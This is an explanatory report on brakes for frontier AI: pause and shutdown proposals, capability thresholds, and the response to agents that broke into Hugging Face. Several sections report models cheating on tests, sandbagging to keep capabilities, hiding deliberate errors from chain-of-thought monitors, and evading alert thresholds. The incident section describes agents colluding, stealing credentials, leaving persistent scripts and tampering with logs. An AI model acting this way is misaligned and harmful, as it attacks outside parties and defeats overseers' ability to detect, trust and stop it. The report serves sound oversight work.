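# Brakes for advanced AI: how pause, slowdown and shutdown mechanisms would work, and where they fail

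## What a brake on AI development means, and who is asking for one

A brake on artificial intelligence is any arrangement by which people can slow, pause or shut down an AI system or the work of building one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for one in June 2026. He told the BBC that the industry was like a car with an accelerator but no brake, and that Anthropic wanted to help build one. Clark's reason, according to Desmarais in *Anthropic calls for ‘brake pedal’ before AI develops itself without human oversight*, was that Claude already did 80% of Anthropic's coding work and could do all of it in a couple of years.

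Clark was talking about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Until recently, people did nearly all of that work. If models take it over, progress depends less on how fast people can think and type and more on how many computer chips a company owns. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human input. In a longer BBC conversation, The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark described one way to use a brake, in which people pause research on AI itself while society absorbs the changes, but keep the benefits of AI for biology and medicine.

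Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro present the evidence for his worry in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published on 4 June 2026. They report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from the newest model, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

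Besides writing code, building a model requires deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. The figures for this work need more careful interpretation. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly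 to full-sized models.

The evidence is thinnest on judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model judged the answers and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology and not "a great leap". Anthropic's numbers are consistent with that reading, since they support a large acceleration of work that people still direct. They also come from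 the company that sells the product. Favaro and Clark themselves write that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

### Where the work can stop

A company builds a frontier model in stages that overlap, and each stage offers something different to stop.

Developers first train a model on thousands of chips, which process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, so they can halt a training run and later resume it from the last copy. The main drawback is the delay. OpenAI halted its biggest run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

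Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks require the model to act as an agent, running code and using tools by itself over many steps. Stopping this stage therefore means halting both the changes to the weights and the copies of the model that are carrying out tasks.

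Staff at AI companies often use a model long before the public does. A brake at this stage can remove their access, or bar them from using the model for AI research while allowing other uses. This stage matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor before any customer has used it.

Meanwhile, evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves, and a bad result can delay all later steps. A test can also need its own brake. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

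At release, the company starts selling inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers or actions. It can delay the launch, limit it to certain customers or withdraw the model afterwards. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two cases from that summer. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of US export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials raised similar concerns. Withdrawal works only while the developer has the only copy of the weights. Once it has published them, anyone with a copy can keep running the model.

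Stopping a release has little effect on the earlier stages. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* excludes release delays from its definition of pacing if laboratories keep building, because capabilities then grow as fast as before. Stopping development, in turn, leaves existing models in use. As 80,000 Hours points out, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

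### Pause, slowdown, throttle and shutdown

A pause is a temporary stop to a specified activity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The same incident led to a shutdown, which ends the operation of a running system. One of the models involved was an internal research prototype. OpenAI wrote in its disclosure of the incident, which Nolan quotes, that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Encryption matters because a model that has only been switched off still exists as a file of weights, and anyone who can open the file can start it again.

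A slowdown, or pacing, limits how fast AI capabilities advance but lets development continue. In an example from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the US government would require each frontier company to devote at least 70% of its computing power to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. If the government raised the customers' share to 100%, the slowdown would become a pause, because no computing power would remain for training.

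Throttling a system means cutting its speed or computing power while it keeps running. Suppose an operator notices that 1,000 copies of an agent are flooding a network with requests. The operator could cut the number to ten, or limit each copy to one action a minute, so that staff can review what the agent is doing before it does more. Throttling differs from a slowdown, which applies to the development of new systems.

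### The parts of a brake

Whichever of these people choose, the arrangement needs the same five parts.

- A trigger, the event or measurement that is supposed to set the brake off. It could be a test score or an accident.
- Someone with the authority to act on the trigger. AI Futures Project suggests that each company name a person who responds to evidence of misbehaviour and can withdraw an internal model. Otherwise a warning may sit in an inbox while colleagues work out whose decision it is.
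- A means of stopping. Inside a company this might be a command that ends every copy of a model and cancels its passwords; for a government it might be a legal order with penalties.
- Confirmation that the stop took effect. For one system, that means establishing that no copy is still running somewhere else. For a company or a country it means checking what a large number of chips are doing, against the wishes of people who may prefer to hide it.
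- Conditions for restarting. If nobody has agreed on these in advance, a pause may end as soon as a competitor launches something, or drag on after its reason has gone.

AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a mandatory pause in the United States, triggered when AI reaches a certain level of capability. The government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, and auditors with access like that of a privileged employee would confirm compliance. Training would resume once the government had a more permanent scheme ready. Even with all of these parts in place, companies could generate training data before the pause and save it for later, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Both would give them a faster start afterwards.

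### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Anthropic's Favaro and Clark argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) can keep up. Anthropic did not call for a pause, but it promised research on the systems that a credible slowdown would require, and meetings with governments, researchers and rival companies.

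Anthropic also says, "If such systems existed, we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is an expectation, not a pledge, and it depends on two conditions that nobody has yet met. Someone must first build the means of checking, and Anthropic's rivals must then slow down or pause in a way that those means can confirm.

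Favaro and Clark explain why the company does not pause first. One laboratory could pause immediately, but that would mainly change which company leads. If the least cautious developers used the time to catch up, everyone could end up less safe. A meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites, is a precedent, but such arms control regimes took decades to build. Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead.

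The essay leaves open three of the five parts of a brake: what triggers a pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. Anthropic has therefore published something short of a design. Scientific American asked the company how the brake would work and got no answer. Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and put the chance of a slowdown at zero, adding that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier, after a funding round that valued it at nearly $1 trillion, and sceptics read the warning as business strategy. The timing proves little about motive, but the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until the two conditions hold, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do under pressure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi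 takes him to mean a pause that China does not join.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Pacing the Frontier (2026), a short joint statement by employees of several competing companies, appeared on 28 July, eight weeks after Anthropic's essay. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools that people would need to control how fast automated AI development advances.

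The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted that the pause never happened. The 2026 signatories ask only for the tools to make a pause possible, with no date for using them.

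The narrower request drew signatures from people who run the research it concerns. Amodei and Clark signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half of the signatories, 533, were from Anthropic, with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,300 by early August. The signatories were a small minority of the staff at each company. One count, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Mowshowitz also remarks on the absence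 of Musk's company xAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Their joint support makes the request hard to dismiss as one firm's marketing. The companies' involvement also helps explain the mild wording. Mowshowitz thinks that choosing "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown" won signatures that a blunter text would have lost. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objects to the mild wording because he thinks "emerging risks" can refer to either today's security failures or human extinction, and readers will assume the former.

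The signatories do not agree on what they want built. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* includes some of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they stay modest. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

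## Deciding when to brake

People can apply a brake because of what a model can do or what one has already done. A capability trigger is usually a test result above an agreed level, and it can go off before anyone is harmed. An incident trigger is an event, such as an agent attacking a real company. OpenAI had one of each in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) identifies the incident as the break-in at Hugging Face and the capability trigger as early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability on the company's own scale.

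### OpenAI's Critical level for hacking

The scale comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a set of rules first published in December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also sufficiently minimise that risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI itself judges whether they would, so the length of any halt depends on its judgement as well as on the test scores.

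A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. That doubt was enough for the company to restrict the model's access to networks and tools, strengthen the encryption of its weights, begin monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and pause internal work that fell short of the new security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. Two days later the company began releasing the model, because its leadership had decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

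The finding needed some interpretation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, says that Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a widely used JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of them in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. The company therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to break into a browser and an operating system without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

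Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone has to decide what counts as "hardened" and how many systems count as "many". OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a company in a greater hurry could have used Irregular's result to argue for the less cautious one.

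### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties its precautions to how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Under the version in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a model crossed the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights against theft by most attackers and add safeguards to stop customers from getting dangerous help. A model crossed the higher threshold if it could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic expected such a model to need stronger security and safeguards. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, so it applied the protections for that threshold as a precaution. Anthropic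 has since rewritten the policy, and now distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones.

Nobody can test this ability directly, since that would mean building a weapon. Companies use substitutes such as questions about laboratory work, and the score can depend on how they count refusals. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But the model had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating what the model knows, the score rose to 90%, above the warning level.

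The thresholds are also rough. OpenAI set provisional warning levels for three of its newer biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says they were difficult to set.

### When the trigger is an incident

An incident can lead to a much faster decision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times across several models. AISI found that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within roughly an hour of discovery.

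Even here, someone must judge what the event means. OpenAI explains in its account of the same exercise that the instructions listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI had also given the agents live internet access to download tools. An agent that defies a clear prohibition is more worrying than one that exploits a gap in its instructions, and the two may call for different responses. Stopping the exercise before settling this question does little harm.

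Incident triggers take effect only after something has gone wrong. That may be tolerable for an agent that pesters strangers online, but the first incident involving a biological weapon could kill a great many people, so companies have to rely on tests for the most serious risks.

### Models that recognise a test

Capability tests rely on the model trying to do well and doing so honestly, but both assumptions have failed. Every model that AISI checked for cheating on its hacking tests tried to cheat by taking actions that were out of scope or forbidden. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is and so trigger a brake unnecessarily.

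A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed. Apollo had given the model goals in some of these tests, and strong goals made deception more likely. To sandbag, a model must suspect that it is being tested. This suspicion, called evaluation awareness, has become common. In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had seen up to then, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

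Apollo also tested Astra over three days, and OpenAI published Apollo's findings in the system card. When set to reason at length, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but given this awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

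OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and letting Astra take the final turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't account for suspicions the models didn't voice.

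AISI's results on Astra are less comforting. AISI placed the model in simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities and trying to slip malicious code into a public project. When AISI explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 runs. AISI reports that Astra carries out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own test, which placed a tempting but forbidden target beside the assigned one, suggested the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden target in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

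Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. The result is much less alarming if the model attacks only in environments it has correctly identified as simulated. But AISI notes that in past security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping. A model that misbehaves because it thinks it is in a test is therefore dangerous when it mistakes a real environment for one.

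Testers sometimes give no verdict, as when Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A trigger therefore needs a rule for missing or worthless results. One option, suggested by OpenAI's decision of 7 August, is to treat the model as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Testers can look for hidden intentions in the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself before it answers or acts. OpenAI has a second model read these notes and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the method works less well on Astra than on its predecessor. Astra writes shorter notes, reveals less in them that is incriminating, and has more control over what they contain.

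Astra has much more control over what it writes in its notes than GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an odd rule about their notes, such as avoiding certain words. When the notes were roughly a thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra managed this in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. AISI measured 93% and 48% in its own version of the test. There is also less to read when a model can solve problems without notes. AISI found that Astra can do this for about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

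The most worrying experiment for capability triggers tested sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its notes caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming tasks, the same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors. OpenAI writes that if the model tried this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

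OpenAI's staff had ordered the deception in that experiment, so it does not show that Astra deceives anyone unprompted. Monitors do much better when they see actions as well as notes. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, such a monitor caught every successful attack. Astra also could not conceal long calculations, which suggests that it cannot yet hide complicated plans. Breaking into a server leaves a trail of actions, but failing a test on purpose looks much like being unable to pass it. The weakness therefore mainly affects the tests that are supposed to give early warning.

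OpenAI does not know what caused the loss, but it is quite confident that changes in the model's architecture are not responsible. A commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, doubts that the loss is unrelated to recurrent depth, a new technique that lets a model do more computation internally before it writes anything. If the technique is responsible, companies may have to choose between a more capable design and one they can supervise.

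### How often an alarm is right

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 1% of model versions are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of the safe ones. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any trigger. Of 10,000 versions, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 80 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 safe versions. Only 80 of the 575 alarms are right, or about 14%.

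Now suppose that dangerous versions hide the behaviour in half the cases. The test catches only 40, while the false alarms stay the same.

| Out of 10,000 model versions | No hiding | Hiding in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous versions caught | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous versions missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| Chance that a version that passes is dangerous | 0.2% | 0.6% |

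A 14% chance of danger can justify a pause. At that level there are about six false alarms for every real one, so braking each time makes sense if missing a dangerous model would do more than six times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. With hiding, it would have to do more than twelve times as much. Either condition is easy to meet for a pause of a few days when the model could help to cause a pandemic, but harder to meet for a pause of a year.

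The usual remedy is to test again. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, 64 dangerous versions and about 25 safe ones fail both, so 72% of the versions that fail twice are dangerous. Evaluation awareness makes retesting less effective, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. Repeating similar tests then clears safe versions that failed by mistake, but doesn't catch dangerous ones that behave well whenever they recognise a test. The second check has to be of a different kind, such as a review of what the model did in ordinary use.

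### The cost of false alarms

Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned users that the model's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may get to review the flagged action, but when software connects to the model directly, the task stops.

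False alarms can also hinder the people a safeguard is meant to protect. Axios reports that the guardrails of US frontier models interfered with Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, so Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Pausing a whole company's research disrupts more work than a smaller response does, and needless pauses make later alarms less credible. After several of them, staff will press for a higher threshold or find reasons to discount the next alarm. Limited first responses, such as cutting off a model's network access for a day, allow a company to act on weak evidence without using up its staff's patience.

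### Fixed rules and human judgement

US stock exchanges have a brake that triggers automatically. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, and no official had to defend the decision while prices were falling.

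The rule works because everyone can see the index, nobody can plausibly dispute it, and a mistaken halt lasts only minutes. AI has no such index. A company chooses its own tests, decides how to count refusals and can retire a test that has become too easy. It can also tell when it is approaching a threshold. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule for its stock market, with halts at 5% and 7%. The rule closed the market early on two days, and China suspended it within a week. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the limit locked them in. An AI company approaching a threshold might similarly hurry a release, or split a model's abilities among several products.

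People can take account of evidence that the rules did not anticipate. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August rested on expert assessments as well as scores, and the company paused some of its work before it had a firm answer, though relying on judgement would also have allowed it to wait. It is sensible to combine the two approaches, with a fixed rule that starts a short pause automatically and people who decide, by a set deadline, whether to extend it. The automatic start removes the temptation to argue before pausing, and the review keeps a false alarm from stopping work for months.

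### People who watch for rare failures

Many plans for a brake rely on a person to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. People do this badly if the system seldom fails. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues, volunteers worked through several tasks in a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but about 33% when its reliability was steady. A person supervising many agents would also have other tasks to attend to.

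People also miss things simply because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A person monitoring a frontier model is even less likely to encounter a real problem. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, serious flags for Astra came up about once in 1,600 tasks. The company's monitor also has a higher alarm level, for behaviour that appears to be part of a broader harmful plan. Outside artificial tests, every alarm at that level has been false, so a reviewer who knows this has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Airports address this problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images so that screeners regularly have something to find. AI companies could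 similarly insert staged incidents among the alarms their staff review.

Automated systems can decide which alarms reach a person, but they also make errors. OpenAI's monitor ranks alerts, and only those with the highest rank summon the security team immediately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a simulated copy of the company's systems, the model sometimes kept its actions from triggering an alert of that rank.

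### Who should hold the authority

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides. The leaders have the best information about the model, but they are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, and a pause hurts both. A smaller version of this conflict arises when ChatGPT pauses a task and asks the user whether to continue, since the user usually wants the task finished.

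Moving the decision outside the company reduces the conflict of interest but slows the response. A regulator would depend on the company for test results and would need legal powers like those in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. An outside body may therefore be better suited to decisions that can wait days, such as whether to allow a release, than to stopping an agent that is already attacking someone.

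Starting a pause can require less authority than ending one. A mistaken one-day pause delays work by a day, so a company can safely let the engineer on duty start one and promise not to punish honest mistakes. A mistaken restart may be impossible to undo, so that decision is better left to several people, including at least one whose pay and career do not depend on the launch.

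## Stopping agents and training runs inside a company

Once someone decides to stop an AI system, other people have to carry out the decision. A single program on one computer can be stopped with a keystroke, but a company testing a frontier model may have tens of thousands of agents running at once, and some of them may have started programs that keep running after the agents stop.

Stopping an agent completely means dealing with both of its parts, which usually run on different machines. The first is the model, which runs on a server of AI chips that many agents share. The second is an ordinary program that sends the model the task, uses a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) to carry out each action the model chooses, and sends back the result. If engineers switch off the model, none of its agents can choose another action, but scripts the agents have already started can keep running.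 Deleting the sandboxes ends the scripts in them, but any other program with access to the model can still use it.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had to stop a large group of agents in July 2026, after they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report covers the incident in detail, as does *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

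The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test includes 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved, and some of those are probably impossible.

On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages through a shared internal server. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that their main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to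 check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet. At 04:38 UTC the next day, an agent first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and at 16:07 the agents ran their own commands on one of the company's machines. Within 13 hours of that, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They copied private source code on 13 July, and Hugging Face cut them off the same day. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The reconstruction begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems.

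Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

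| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19th, from 17:37 UTC | ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20th | All new ExploitGym runs, 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and outbound network access from research sandboxes |
| By the 23rd | Everything running on the prototype's model family, according to staff reports; OpenAI also locked down the weights |
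| 25th | All training and inference for the prototype and models derived from it |
| 29th | One more saved version from the same family, which the earlier shutdown had missed |

These dates come from OpenAI alone, since its agreement with METR excluded OpenAI's response. The entries for the 25th and 29th suggest that the report of a complete shutdown on the 23rd was premature.

### Stopping a group of agents

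Responders first need a list of every running copy. They can compile one from the software that assigns jobs to machines, the servers that run the model, and the accounts that agents use, and then investigate any differences between these sources. The search must also cover other models. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model from the prototype found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

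Next, responders cancel the running jobs and block new ones, because automated systems often restart jobs that fail. Stopping only some of the agents may not end an attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of every central coordinator that METR had identified. METR could not find out why. Activity against Hugging Face dropped, but other agents had access to the same message board, and over the next day agents stole more credentials and copied the source code.

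Responders also have to cancel the agents' credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let them into other systems), including any the agents stole or created. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Some keys can generate new credentials, so responders have to replace those keys as well, or the agents can get back in.

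It may be best to cut network access before doing any of this, because the cut is easy to reverse and protects outsiders while responders are still counting agents. The block has to cover indirect routes, since the agents in this incident reached the internet from sandboxes that had no direct connection to it.

The agents had left a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. It would have kept checking even if OpenAI had switched off every chip it owned. Only Hugging Face could remove the script, so a company in OpenAI's position has to find the owners of any affected machines and tell them what to look for.

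Responders must preserve records before they delete anything. OpenAI traced the attack using files it had saved from the agents' outside account, and would have lost that evidence if it had wiped the account first. Agents can also falsify records. METR found that agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". METR saw only small-scale tampering but could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's example unless OpenAI means a separate set of logs. Either way, investigators need records kept where agents cannot alter them.

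Finally, someone has to confirm that nothing is still running. The version that OpenAI missed until 29 July had little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook. A thorough check compares independent sources, such as requests to the model, network traffic and chip activity. Staff can also try the cancelled credentials to make sure they no longer work. All of this is laborious even when the model does nothing to hinder its shutdown.

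### Stopping a training run

A training run is easier to stop than an agent because the company controls the machines. Engineers let the current step finish, save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights and whatever else the software needs to resume) and release the chips.

Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and saves a checkpoint every hour. If the power fails without warning, the company loses half an hour of work on average, worth $10,000. If engineers save a checkpoint before stopping the run, the company loses almost nothing. Leaving the chips idle costs much more, $480,000 a day, unless the company finds other work for them.

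Stopping a reinforcement learning run also requires all the steps for stopping agents. OpenAI's agents first posted messages for one another during a training run in May 2026, two months before the attack.

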